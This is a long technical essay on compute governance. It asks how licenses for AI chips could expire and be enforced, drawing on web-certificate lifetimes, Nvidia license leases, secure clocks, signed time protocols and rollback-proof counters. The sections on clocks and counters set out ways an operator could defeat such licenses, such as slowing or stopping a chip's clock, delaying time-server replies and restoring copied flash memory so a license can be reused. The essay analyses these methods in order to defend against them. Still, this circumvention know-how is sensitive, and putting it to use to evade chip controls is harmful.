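The web is now moving to shorter windows on a very large scale. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm which site it has reached, and browsers show a warning when the certificate has expired. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, published a ballot to cut the longest permitted validity from 398 days to 47. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the steps:

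| Certificate issued from | Longest validity |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The current limit is therefore 200 days. DigiCert, a large issuer, has limited its certificates to 199 days since February 24, 2026.

The same ballot also limits how long an issuer can reuse a check that the applicant controls a web address. By the end of the schedule, the check can be no more than ten days old. A chip issuer could likewise set separate limits for licenses and the checks behind them. For example, it could renew licenses automatically twice a day based on a location check from the past week, and refuse once the check was too old. Otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every renewal or keep renewing licenses based on an old check indefinitely. Reusing a check gives a smuggled chip more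 time to run before the issuer detects the move, but if the issuer decides to cut off a chip, it can still do so at the next renewal.

Certificates are good evidence that organizations can renew signed files routinely, and the three-year schedule gives them time to automate renewal. They are weaker evidence that owners would accept chips that stop working when a license expires, because a server keeps working after its certificate expires, and its owner can usually install a new one quickly. The 47-day limit is also more than two years away, so nobody yet knows how many sites will miss renewals under it.

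Nvidia runs a closer analogue, a licensing system for software that lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one server) share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server. According to Luk (2021), the administrator can set the loan to last anywhere from ten minutes to seven days. The machines are meant to renew after about 15% of the loan has passed. With seven-day loans, they can therefore tolerate an outage of almost six days, and halting them by refusing renewal takes six and a half days on average.

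If someone cuts the power to a virtual machine without shutting it down, the machine doesn't return its borrowed license, which can then be unavailable to other machines for seven days. NVIDIA advises administrators who often do this to shorten the loan period. A chip license tied to one device would avoid the problem, because no other chip could use it.

License servers need licenses too. According to NVIDIA, since version 3.4 of its system, the license file on a server at the customer's own site has been valid for three years from the day of download. That is reasonable for selling software, but it would defeat a government scheme. An operator's own server could go on renewing seven-day licenses for three years, so the time to halt would be up to three years and a week. Any local server that renews licenses on the issuer's behalf must therefore have a short license too.

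### When a license expires by accident

On December 6, 2018, millions of O2 customers in the United Kingdom lost mobile data for most of the day, and SoftBank's customers in Japan also lost service. Both companies used network equipment from Ericsson, which traced the main fault to an expired certificate in its software. The expiry disabled equipment in several countries at once, although nobody had decided to withdraw permission from these networks.

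Long windows can make this kind of accident more likely. If a site renews its license every three years, the person who did it last time may have left, and nobody has tested the procedure since. A site that renews twice a day will find a broken procedure within hours, and will have time to fix it if each license lasts much longer than the interval between renewals.

A rough model shows how much that margin is worth. Suppose a site loses contact with the issuer ten times a year, for six hours on average, and that the lengths of the outages follow an exponential distribution, in which long outages quickly become rare. In both schedules below, the chips renew every 12 hours:

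| Window | Chance that an outage stops a given chip | Stops per chip per year | Average time to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.9% | 0.6 | 18 hours |
| 3 days | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 2.75 days |

In the model, adding two days to the license reduces stops from one every 20 months to one every 5,000 years. The second figure is far too optimistic, because real outages can also come from floods, wars and unpaid bills, which can last for weeks and don't fit a simple distribution. Still, the model suggests that a one-day window is dangerously short for ordinary network faults and that three days would cover nearly all of them. For the rare long outages, a site needs another route to the issuer more than it needs a longer license.

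The issuer can fail as well, and then every site loses renewals at once. It should expect to need as much time to recover from an outage as its customers do, and keep separate signing centers that can take over within that time. Gray and Cheriton show that a server recovering from a crash can honor the leases it granted earlier without a list of them, as long as it stores the longest term it granted and waits that long. An issuer that had lost its database could find the last possible expiry in the same way.

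### Grace periods

A grace period lets a chip keep working for a time *G* after its license expires. It has the same effect as making the license longer by *G*, though owners may find it reassuring. The outage tolerance and the average time to halt both rise by *G*, and the renewal load stays the same. If the operator renews every 15 days, a 30-day license with a seven-day grace period behaves exactly like a 37-day license.

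For the example cluster, that week would raise the average time to halt from 22.5 to 29.5 days, and the average computation after refusal to just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the week is meant to warn the owner, the chip can instead give the warning before the license expires, without delaying the halt.

An emergency extension is better. When a site reports a disaster, the issuer signs an extra short-term license and sends it by whatever route still works. A defiant operator gains nothing, because the issuer must approve each extension. But this doesn't help a site that has lost all contact, and the issuer must keep staff on call at all hours.

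### Staggered expiry

If all the chips at a site renew their licenses at the same moment, the licenses also expire at the same moment. Staggering the renewals evenly doesn't change the average time until a chip stops, but it makes the site shut down gradually. With 30-day licenses renewed at the midpoint, a synchronized site stops all at once between 15 and 30 days after the issuer refuses renewal, while a staggered site loses its first chips on day 15 and its last on day 30. Staggering makes the decline predictable, but the issuer gives up the chance of an early complete halt.

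Honest owners face a similar choice. In an 18-day outage, a synchronized site has a one in five chance of losing every chip and otherwise loses none, while a staggered site is certain to lose a fifth of its chips. For a business that serves many small customers, losing a fifth is much better than risking all of them. For a training job whose chips all work in step, losing a fifth may stop the whole job until staff rearrange it. It would make sense to give the chips in one job the same expiry date and to stagger the dates between jobs.

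A site could also give a few chips shorter licenses as an early warning that renewals have failed. Suppose 1% of the chips had one-day licenses and the rest had three-day licenses, all renewed every 12 hours. If renewals failed, the first chips would stop about two days before the others. Staff would almost certainly notice, and the shorter licenses would not increase the time to halt. An ordinary alarm would be cheaper, but staff would be more likely to ignore it.

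### Slowing down before stopping

A chip could slow down gradually instead of stopping on a single date. The drawbacks depend on whether the slowdown starts before or after the license expires.

If the chip runs at full speed until a 30-day license expires and then slows steadily to a halt over ten days, a defiant operator gets the equivalent of five more days at full speed, or 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the example cluster.

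If the chip instead slows over the last ten days of the license, the final date stays the same and the operator loses five days' work. The average computation after refusal falls from 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An honest owner who renews on day 15 sees no slowdown. This version seems clearly better, though an owner whose renewal fails is guaranteed only five days at full speed instead of 15, followed by ten days of declining speed in which to fix the problem.

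A chip that slows down without a valid license can confuse its users, however. Nvidia's virtual machines also perform worse without a license, and in at least one organization, staff noticed the poor performance and only later traced it to missing licenses. The chip should therefore report clearly why it is slowing down.

The slowdown could stop at 1% of a chip's normal performance, as RAND proposes for expired chips. At that speed, the example cluster would need almost eight years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This would limit training adequately, but not the use of a small, dangerous model that someone has already trained.

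### Shortening the window in a crisis

An issuer that uses long licenses in normal times cannot quickly switch to short ones when trouble seems likely, because the long licenses already on the chips stay valid until they expire. Suppose the issuer changes from 30-day licenses to one-day licenses. Cooperative operators would receive a one-day license at their next scheduled renewal, which is 7.5 days away on average and 15 at most. An operator who expected a refusal would keep running on the old license for up to 30 days.

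Web certificates have the same lag. Their maximum lifetime fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, but a 398-day certificate issued the day before remains valid until mid-April 2027.

The issuer could demand that operators load the shorter license at once and prove it with a signed report from each chip. That would quickly show which operators were unwilling, but it would not stop their chips any sooner. Operators who complied would have to renew thirty times as often, and the longest outage they could tolerate would drop from 15 days to 12 hours, perhaps just as a crisis was disrupting networks. A sudden change might also look like preparation for a shutdown and push some operators to attack the locks.

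Lengthening a license is much easier than shortening one, because the operator wants the longer license and will load it immediately. This favors short licenses by default, with longer ones for sites that have flooded or lost their network. Some operators would make false claims, so the issuer would have to check them and limit how many extensions were outstanding at once.

### Choosing a window

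The right length depends first on what the license is for. If the only aim is to make smuggling unprofitable, the license has to expire early in a chip's working life. With a 180-day license, a stolen chip runs for 135 days on average, about 7% of a five-year life. Few buyers would pay much for that, so a license of three to six months is short enough, and it spares honest owners most of the risk.

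To limit training after a refusal, the window has to depend on the number of chips. Gray and Cheriton let the server choose a different term for each client, and an issuer could do the same for each owner. The table gives the longest window that keeps computation below a chosen limit even in the worst case, with each chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

| Chips under one owner | Limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
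|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A university with a thousand chips could renew twice a year under the stricter limit. The issuer would have to count chips by their real owner. Otherwise, a company with 100,000 chips could split them among ten subsidiaries and get a one-month license for each. Faster chips would need proportionally shorter licenses.

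For a connected site with 100,000 chips, a three-day license renewed every 12 hours looks like the best starting point. After a refusal, the site would perform an average of 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold that Anthropic recommends, and it could always run for two and a half days without contact. An owner with a million chips would perform ten times as many operations in the same three days. Cutting that owner's license to seven hours would expose it to ordinary network faults, so an issuer would probably do better to keep the three days and accept the higher limit.

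A site without a network connection can't renew its license every 12 hours. It might need a 30-day license, which would let 100,000 chips perform up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations after the issuer refuses to renew it. An issuer that found this unacceptable could allow only smaller clusters to operate offline.

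## Whether a chip in its owner's hands can know the time

A 30-day license limits what a disconnected site can do after being refused a new license only if its chips can detect when the 30 days have passed. The site's operator controls the building, the power and the network, and gains if the chips' clocks run slow, stop or jump back. A fast clock usually hurts the operator because licenses expire early, though it helps an operator who already holds licenses for later months. Preventing a chip's clock from falling far behind therefore matters more than making it accurate.

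### How much a slow clock is worth

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no crystal vibrates at exactly its rated frequency. A clock that is 50 parts per million slow falls behind by about 130 seconds in 30 days, and by just over two hours in five years. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, gives larger errors for clocks that nobody corrects. It reports that cheap quartz can drift by several minutes a day, and crystals that a small oven keeps at a steady temperature by a few seconds. Even if a clock lost five minutes a day, a 30-day license would last only two and a half hours too long.

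Deliberately slowing the clock can gain much more time. If a clock runs slow by a fraction *s*, a license with time *L* left lasts *L*/(1 − *s*). Slowing the clock by 1% adds about 7 hours to a 30-day license, enough for the example cluster of 100,000 chips to do about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Slowing it by 10% adds 3.3 days and about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than the threshold at which Anthropic recommends that regulation begin.

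Nasrullah and Anwar divide clock attacks into three kinds. "Time travel" moves a clock backward or forward, and "time warping" makes it run slow or fast. The third makes a clock less precise, for example accurate only to a second instead of a millisecond. This loss of precision could disrupt a database, but it would hardly affect a license that lasts for days.

| Change to the clock | Effect on a license with 30 days left | What the design must guarantee |
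|---|---|---|
| Jumps back a week | 7 extra days for each jump | The time never decreases |
| Stops | No expiry until the clock restarts | The chip halts if its clock stops |
| Runs 10% slow | 3.3 extra days | A firm limit on how slow the clock can run |
| Runs fast or jumps forward | Early expiry | The operator holds no licenses for later dates |
| Becomes accurate only to a second | About a second either way | Nothing |

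An issuer can allow for a slow clock by shortening the license, if it knows how slow the clock can run. If no clock can run more than 10% slow and the issuer wants every chip off within 30 days, it can issue 27-day licenses. Shortening the license doesn't work if the operator can stop the clock.

### The crystal and the counter

A crystal supplies a steady signal, a counter counts the pulses from power-on, and software converts the count into a date. The software needs the crystal's frequency and a starting date, which usually comes from a network or a battery-powered real-time clock. An operator could interfere with the signal, the count or the conversion.

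On processors that use RISC-V, an open-source chip design, the time register counts ticks since the last restart, but *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) explains that any firmware with the highest level of privilege can set that register. This matters for AI chips because Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 RISC-V processors on each GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne.

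If secure boot works, an operator can't simply install firmware that sets the clock back, and would have to find a flaw in the manufacturer's own. Such flaws are common. Nasrullah and Anwar count 22 in the trusted software for Nvidia's Tegra processors between 2018 and 2023, 17 of them critical. (Tegra is a line for small devices, not data centers.)

An attacker who controls the operating system can change the count on Intel processors, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). Nasrullah and Anwar describe ARM's counter as write-protected, but privileged software can change the offset that ARM's virtual machine support adds to the count. Newer Intel and AMD server processors do protect the time inside certain virtual machines, even from the software that manages them.

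The conversion from ticks to seconds can also go wrong. Processors change speed to save energy, and if privileged software changes the speed without updating the clock's conversion rate, the clock keeps using the old rate. Counters that run at a fixed speed prevent this. Nasrullah and Anwar recommend a fixed-speed counter that no software can write to, with a separate processor to fetch the correct time.

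None of this protects the crystal. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an experiment in which a crystal's frequency changed with the power of a laser aimed at it, because the light warmed the crystal. An insider could disrupt industrial equipment this way and leave no digital trace. Chip makers' laser detectors may miss the attack because they monitor the chip, and the crystal is outside it. Nasrullah and Anwar suggest adapting a watchdog circuit that uses a second oscillator to check the clock signal for irregularities.

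The obvious precaution for an AI chip is to seal the crystal inside the tamper-proof enclosure with the real-time clock and its battery. This would keep out lasers and substitute signals. An operator could still warm the whole enclosure, but that would change a typical crystal's frequency by far less than 1%. O'Gara and colleagues also want researchers to study whether an operator could change the clock's rate by interfering with its power supply.

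The clock would then be only as secure as the enclosure. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne don't know how well they would resist an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out much more heat than these devices do.

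### The clock in a security chip

Many servers already have another clock inside a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs reports about the machine. However, the TPM's owner can adjust the clock's rate. Bettinger and colleagues estimate that the clock could run up to 32.5% fast or slow, and at the slowest rate a 30-day license would last 44 days. The TPM specification permits this adjustment, so a manufacturer that wanted to use the clock for licensing would have to remove the setting.

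The TPM also sits outside the main processor, and the operator's software carries its messages and can delay them. T3E, a 2023 system that takes its time from a TPM, limits how many times a program may use each timestamp, so the program slows down if new timestamps arrive late. T3E relies on its user to notice the slowdown, but under a license scheme that user is the operator, who would be causing the delay. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) argues that the error in the program's time has no limit if the program never gives up waiting for a new timestamp.

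Intel once offered trusted time as a built-in function for protected programs on its processors, but it has deprecated that function since 2020.

### What a signed time proves

A chip could get the time from a trusted server instead of relying on its own clock. If the server signs a message giving the time as noon on June 10, the chip can check the signature to confirm that noon on June 10 has passed. The signature can't show how long ago that was, because the operator may have kept the message for a month before passing it to the chip.

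A signed time proves only that the current time is no earlier than the time signed. To detect that a license ending on June 30 has expired, the chip would need a message signed after June 30, and the operator has no reason to deliver one.

Signed times are still useful while the site cooperates. Each new license can include the date it was signed, and the chip can move its clock forward to that date if the clock has fallen behind. Delays then don't build up from one license to the next, as long as the chip records the latest date it has received.

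If the chip sends a nonce with its request and starts a timer, it can also work out the latest the current time could be. The server signs the nonce together with the current time, so it must have signed the reply after the chip sent the request. If the signed time is *T* and the reply arrives after a wait of *w*, the real time on arrival is between *T* and *T* + *w*.

Suppose the server signs its reply at noon on June 10. If the reply arrives two seconds after the chip sent its request, the time is at most two seconds past noon. If the operator holds the reply for ten days, the chip can establish only that the date is between June 10 and June 20.

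When a chip that enforces a license asks for the time, it should assume the latest time consistent with the reply. Delaying the reply then doesn't help the operator, because the delay can only make the license expire early. The chip could also reject any reply that takes longer than, say, ten seconds.

Both rules depend on the timer that measures *w*. If the operator can pause it while the chip stays powered and keeps its nonce, a delay of ten days can look like two seconds. But the timer doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if it runs at half speed, a ten-second limit keeps the real delay below 20 seconds. Cutting the power doesn't hide the delay, as long as the chip loses the nonce when it loses power.

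A good short timer is therefore enough for learning the date, but a long license also needs a clock that keeps time between requests, because the operator can block the next one. The issuer could require the chip to stop after three days without a fresh time, but each time check would then amount to renewing a three-day license. At a site that can go 30 days without contact, enforcing the license depends entirely on the chips' own clocks.

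### Time over a network

Most computers on the internet set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer sends a request at *T*<sub>1</sub> by its own clock. The server receives it at *T*<sub>2</sub> and replies at *T*<sub>3</sub> by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at *T*<sub>4</sub> by the computer's clock. The computer estimates that its clock is behind by

θ = (*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>)/2

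This is correct only if the request and the reply take equally long. If someone delays just the reply by ten seconds, *T*<sub>4</sub> rises by ten and the estimate falls by five, so the computer sets its clock five seconds behind the true time. A licensed chip can avoid this error by assuming the latest possible time instead of the midpoint of the possible range.

Network Time Security (NTS), a newer standard, authenticates the messages so that nobody on the route can forge or change them, but it doesn't prevent delays. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a mathematical result that delay attacks are impossible only if messages take the shortest path between the two machines, which the internet doesn't guarantee.

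Asking several servers for the time over different routes can help if the attacker controls only one of the routes. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that this fails if one malicious device sits on all of them. A data center's owner could install such a device, because every route to the chips passes through the data center's own network.

The protocol in *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) suits licensing better because it uses a nonce. The server signs the time, an estimate of its own error and a value derived from the client's request. It gives the error in whole seconds, which is precise enough for any license that lasts hours or days.

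One Roughtime signature can cover many requests, which would help an issuer serving millions of chips. The server computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each request, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs that one. Each client receives the hashes it needs to confirm that its request was included. For a batch of a million requests, each client would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

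Roughtime can also expose a dishonest server. A client can question several servers in turn and derive each nonce from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. If a later reply gives an earlier time than the stated margins of error allow, at least one server is wrong, and the client has signed evidence of it. This feature might suit treaty members that run their own time servers and distrust each other's. In spring 2026, Ladd and Dansarie's draft was with the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, for publication as an experimental protocol.

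With any of these protocols, the operator can still block every message from outside. The chip can detect that messages from the time servers have stopped, but it can't distinguish deliberate blocking from a broken network link. It must then either stop or rely on its own clock.

### Time from satellites

A site with no network connection could still get the date from GPS through a rooftop antenna. But ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no digital signature, so a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate them. The operator, who also owns the antenna, can more easily replace it with a device that generates false signals.

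Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their messages. The service started on July 24, 2025, after a public trial that began in November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) says that no other satellite navigation provider offered open authentication to civilian users. Receivers don't have to store secret keys. The signatures also make the signals unpredictable and therefore difficult to replay, according to GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*.

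That helps less with licenses than with navigation. The signals are unpredictable, so an attacker can't produce them in advance, but an operator evading a license could record one and play it to the chip a week later. The recording's signature is genuine, but like any signed time, it shows only the earliest the current date could be. A receiver whose clock is still running may notice the time jump back, but one that has just lost the time has nothing to compare the recording with.

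Satellites can't solve this with a nonce, because they broadcast the same message to everyone. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that any one-way time signal is vulnerable to delay. Makers of timing equipment therefore add separate defenses. Oscilloquartz, for example, combines Galileo's signatures with its own technology for detecting recorded signals, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA enhances secure GNSS timing for critical infrastructure*.

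O'Gara and colleagues consider using satellites to check a chip's location, and say that a secure clock near the chip may be needed to detect replayed signals. A chip with such a clock could already enforce an expiry date, and would need the satellites only to correct the clock's small errors.

### Triad and the attacks on it

The closest experiments come from cloud computing, where a customer may not trust the company that owns the server. The customer can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents even the operating system can't read or change. But the operating system still controls when the program runs. If it pauses the program for an hour, the program can't measure how long the pause lasted.

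Fernandez and colleagues designed Triad to keep time despite such pauses. Three protected programs, or nodes, run on networked servers, and each keeps time with its processor's counter. After a pause, a node treats its own time as unreliable and requests the time from the other two. It contacts an outside time server only if both of them have also just been paused.

Each node also checks the counter's speed by counting how many simple instructions it can execute in two milliseconds. If the two measures differ by more than 5%, the node shuts down. (A clock running 5% slow would stretch a 30-day license by about a day and a half.)

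Fernandez and colleagues tested Triad only without an attacker. The average errors of the three clocks were all under half a millisecond, and the largest single error was 28 milliseconds. The nodes almost never needed the time server, with one request recorded in a 500-second run.

Bettinger and colleagues did so in 2025, using their own version of Triad because its code was not public. They ran three nodes and a time server on one 32-core machine and gave the attacker control of one node's operating system.

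The weakness was in how a node measures the speed of its counter. It requests replies from the time server either immediately or after one second, and compares how far the counter advances in each case. The attacker delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds, so the node counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second. It overestimated the counter's frequency by 10%, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. The instruction check did not detect this, because neither the counter nor the processor had changed speed.

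At that rate, a 30-day license would last 33 days. When the operating system paused the slow node often, the other two nodes kept correcting it, and it never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind. But the attacker controls the pauses, and when they were rare, the node seldom checked its clock against theirs and kept losing time. Users wouldn't have noticed, since the attack didn't make the service any less available.

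In a second attack, the researchers delayed the immediate replies instead. The node's clock gained 113 milliseconds per second, and the error spread to the honest nodes, because a Triad node adopts a neighbor's time if it is later than its own. An operator would rarely want this, but a saboteur could use it to make someone else's licenses expire early.

An AI chip could use a version of Triad's instruction check to compare its calendar clock with the clock that drives its arithmetic. In the 2025 tests, with the processor at a fixed speed, the number of instructions counted in about five milliseconds typically varied by five parts per million, and a chip could compare its two clocks just as closely. To avoid detection, an operator would have to slow both clocks by the same factor. The license would then last longer, but the operator would get no extra computation, as with a license that counts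 cycles.

The manufacturer would have to set the expected ratio between the two clocks at the factory, because Triad's nodes went wrong by learning theirs over a network the attacker controlled. The check also can't run while the chip is switched off, when only the calendar clock runs.

### TriHaRd's stricter checks

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for Triad. The replacement's nodes measure their counters over a period such as 100 seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second has much less effect. The nodes compare clocks but never copy each other's time, which prevents a fast clock's error from spreading to other nodes.

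Each node also treats its own time as unreliable after 1.5 seconds, even if nothing has paused it, so an attacker can't avoid the checks by leaving the node undisturbed. Before a node can give out the time again, its time must agree with the time server's and with that of enough neighbors, and those neighbors must confirm the agreement. In a group of three, one neighbor is enough.

The researchers again ran three nodes on one machine and tried to slow one of them. Its clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, while a Triad node under a similar attack lost 93 milliseconds every second. The attacked node could supply timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the unattacked nodes. When the attacker made a node's clock run fast, it soon differed from the neighboring nodes' clocks, and the node stopped supplying timestamps.

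If an AI chip worked only while it had a verified time, an operator in the position of the TriHaRd attacker would lose 40% of the chip's output and gain a fraction of a millisecond. These results are strong for attacks through software and the network, but neither study tested tampering with a clock's crystal, which an operator with years of physical access could try.

### When one operator owns every clock

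TriHaRd assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. In a data center under license, the operator controls all of them. If every clock runs 10% slow, they all agree, and a vote among them confirms the wrong time.

The comparison with the time server doesn't make up for this. Bettinger and colleagues acknowledge that a slowed node can seem to agree with the server if someone delays the server's replies, and they rely on honest neighboring nodes to detect this.

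The issuer could arrange for honest neighbors outside the data center, run by other companies or other governments. The chips would then need a network link, which would also let them get the date from a single trusted server by sending it a nonce. Outside votes would help more if the time server itself might be dishonest. A government that ran the only server could sign old dates for its own chips. If chips instead required matching times from three of five governments, at least three would have to cheat together to fool them.

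The operator's own chips could still help protect each other's clocks from tampering if each chip adopted the latest time that any of its neighbors reported, as Triad's nodes do, instead of voting. To delay expiry, the operator would then have to slow every clock in the cluster, because even one at normal speed would pull the others forward. With ordinary drift of 50 parts per million, the fastest clock would make the licenses expire about two minutes early each month.

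This rule would bring back the fault that TriHaRd removed, since one broken or sabotaged clock could make every license on the site expire. To limit the damage, a chip that detected a large discrepancy between clocks could halt and request the time from the issuer instead of jumping forward. That would protect the license from a false date, but the chip would stay halted until the issuer replied, which could take days at a site that relies on couriers.

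The operator could also block the messages in which chips report the time. This would be hard during a large training job if the chips included the time in the data they exchange for training. It would be easy with chips that work alone, each of which could rely only on its own sealed clock.

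## Whether a chip can keep a record that its owner cannot rewind

A license for a set amount of use needs no clock, but the chip has to record which licenses it has already used. In Petrie's 2024 design, that record is the serial number of the last license used. The chip must keep this number through every power cut, and it sits in a building that the operator controls. If the operator can restore an earlier number, they can reuse one license for the life of the chip.

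### How license 7 works twice

An AI chip could keep its record in ordinary flash memory beside it on the circuit board, and sign the record with a secret key so that nobody else can forge one.

1. The record reads "last license used: 6", and the operator copies the contents of the memory.
2. The operator loads license 7. The chip accepts it because 7 is higher than 6, changes the record to 7 and works for 5.8 days.
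3. When the allowance runs out, the operator switches the chip off and restores the copy.
4. The chip starts, reads "last license used: 6", finds its own valid signature and accepts license 7 again.

The signature proves that the chip wrote the record and that nobody has altered it. Both are also true of the old copy, so the signature can't prove that the chip hasn't written a newer record since. Petrie makes this point about signing, and *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) points out that encryption has the same limit.

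Adding a counter doesn't help if the counter is in the same memory as the data. *Opal* (2026), a design for keeping an AI assistant's memories with an untrusted cloud provider, has the user's device supply the counter, because the provider could otherwise restore an old counter together with the old data that matches it.

While the chip has power, it can keep a fingerprint of the record in its internal memory and detect if someone swaps the record, but switching the chip off erases the fingerprint. Chockler and Gotsman describe the same gap in trusted execution environments, which protect a program only while it runs. *Rollbaccine* (2025) says that a restarted program can't distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash. The chip therefore needs at least one number that survives a power cut and that the operator can't return to an earlier value.

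### The iPhone's passcode counter

The best-known public test of this attack was on a phone. In early 2016, the FBI was trying to get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone 5c. The phone imposed growing delays after several wrong passcodes and could erase its data after ten. Outside experts suggested copying the memory and restoring it after every few guesses, which would reset the count of wrong guesses. The FBI's director, James Comey, said this method didn't work.

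Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that the phone's count of passcode guesses could be rewound with parts that cost less than $100. He detached the phone's memory chip, worked out Apple's undocumented way of communicating with it, and restored the old count after every six guesses. Each round took about 90 seconds, so he could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 40 hours. He could also prepare one working copy of the chip while another was in the phone, which would cut the time to about 20 hours.

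Apple had added obstacles, including strong glue and hidden memory areas that made simple copies fail. Skorobogatov judged that most of these obstacles relied more on secrecy than on sound design.

Wear on its memory gave the phone a little more protection. Flash memory of this kind survives a few thousand rewrites. Guessing a four-digit code takes at most 1,667 rewrites, but guessing a six-digit code could take more than 160,000, which would probably destroy the memory. An attacker with a supply of copies of the memory could still guess a six-digit code in about three months.

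Neither wear on the flash nor the time it takes to restore it would protect a license, because the operator needs only one restoration per license instead of one for every six guesses. If each license lasts 5.8 days, that is about 315 restorations in five years, well within what the flash can survive.

Having to modify many chips is a bigger obstacle, but perhaps not big enough. If the parts for each AI chip also cost $100, the parts for 10,000 chips would cost $1 million, or 0.1% of the budget of the secret billion-dollar project that Petrie's 2025 paper treats as its main opponent. Labor and damaged boards would add to the cost, and an AI chip's circuit board differs from a phone's. Still, ordinary flash memory outside the chip seems clearly inadequate for recording licenses.

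### One-way fuses

A fuse in a chip is a tiny link that an electric current breaks permanently. An antifuse starts open and closes permanently. Restoring old data can't undo either change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest unary counting, in which the chip burns one fuse for each license. After license 7, seven fuses are burned, and the chip will accept only a license with a higher number.

The drawback of fuses is that they can record only a limited number of licenses. Petrie suggests using the spare fuses on existing chips, but guesses that each chip has only tens or hundreds of them. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) gives one changed bit per update as the theoretical minimum for this kind of record. Since a fuse can change only once, 100 fuses can record at most 100 licenses, regardless of the encoding.

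The table shows how often a chip could use a new license if the fuses had to last five years:

| Fuses available | One new license every |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 50 | 37 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 316 | 5.8 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours |

With Petrie's 5.8-day sample license, a busy chip with 100 spare fuses would run out of them in 19 months. He proposes putting a larger allowance in each license. But if the issuer stopped signing just after the example cluster of 100,000 chips had loaded 18-day licenses, the cluster could still do up to 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

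Each restart also uses up a fuse, because it wipes the allowance and the chip then needs another license. A chip that restarts once a month would use two 18-day licenses each month, and its 100 fuses would last just over four years. The issuer also has to avoid gaps in the numbering. If it skipped from license 42 to license 60 to cancel the ones in between, a chip that counts in unary would burn 18 fuses at once.

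A chip could save fuses by burning one each time it starts instead of one for each license. Each license would specify which start it was for and stop working at the next one. The chip would track license serial numbers in ordinary memory until it lost power. With 100 fuses, the chip could restart 20 times a year for five years, and the issuer could make licenses as short as it liked. The site would need new licenses after every restart, but the issuer could send a few in advance for the next start.

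*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) uses a similar method to protect a database of secrets. The program advances a hardware counter when it starts, before it accepts any request, but not for each later change. This spares the counter, which wears out with use.

New chips could have more fuses. A variant of Petrie's 2025 off-switch design replaces each random number with a block ID and a license count, and stores the count in antifuses. Daily licenses for five years require 1,826 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000 for each block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 blocks.

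Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from a shared circuit. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable this supply. If a block added to its allowance while the antifuse stayed unchanged, it would accept the same license again. The block should therefore check that the antifuse has changed before adding to its allowance. Cutting the supply would then only stop the chip from accepting licenses.

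This variant also makes stockpiling easier, because an operator can predict the next count, unlike the next random number, and request license 58 before using license 57. The issuer would have to limit how many licenses each block could receive in a given time.

### Counters and protected flash

Rewritable memory can record many more licenses than fuses can, provided that only the license checker can lower or replace the recorded number. One option is the TPM, a security chip already in many servers. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, found its limits severe when they designed rollback protection for general software. The TPM specification required chips to provide at least 1,280 bytes of permanent memory and to allow at least one counter increment every five seconds. In their tests, each write to this memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds, and they expected the memory to survive about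 100,000 writes.

A program that saves its state every second would use up 100,000 writes in less than 28 hours, while a chip that uses two licenses a day would take 137 years. Most rollback research aims to make counters faster and longer-lasting, but a license scheme mainly needs a counter that the owner cannot reset. Speed and endurance matter only if the scheme also saves the remaining allowance.

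Intel's experience is discouraging. SGX, its system for running protected programs, once offered those programs counters, which were stored outside the processor in the flash memory that also held the machine's startup software. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested the counters and found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. More seriously for licensing, anyone could delete all the counters by reinstalling Intel's software or removing the battery from the circuit board.

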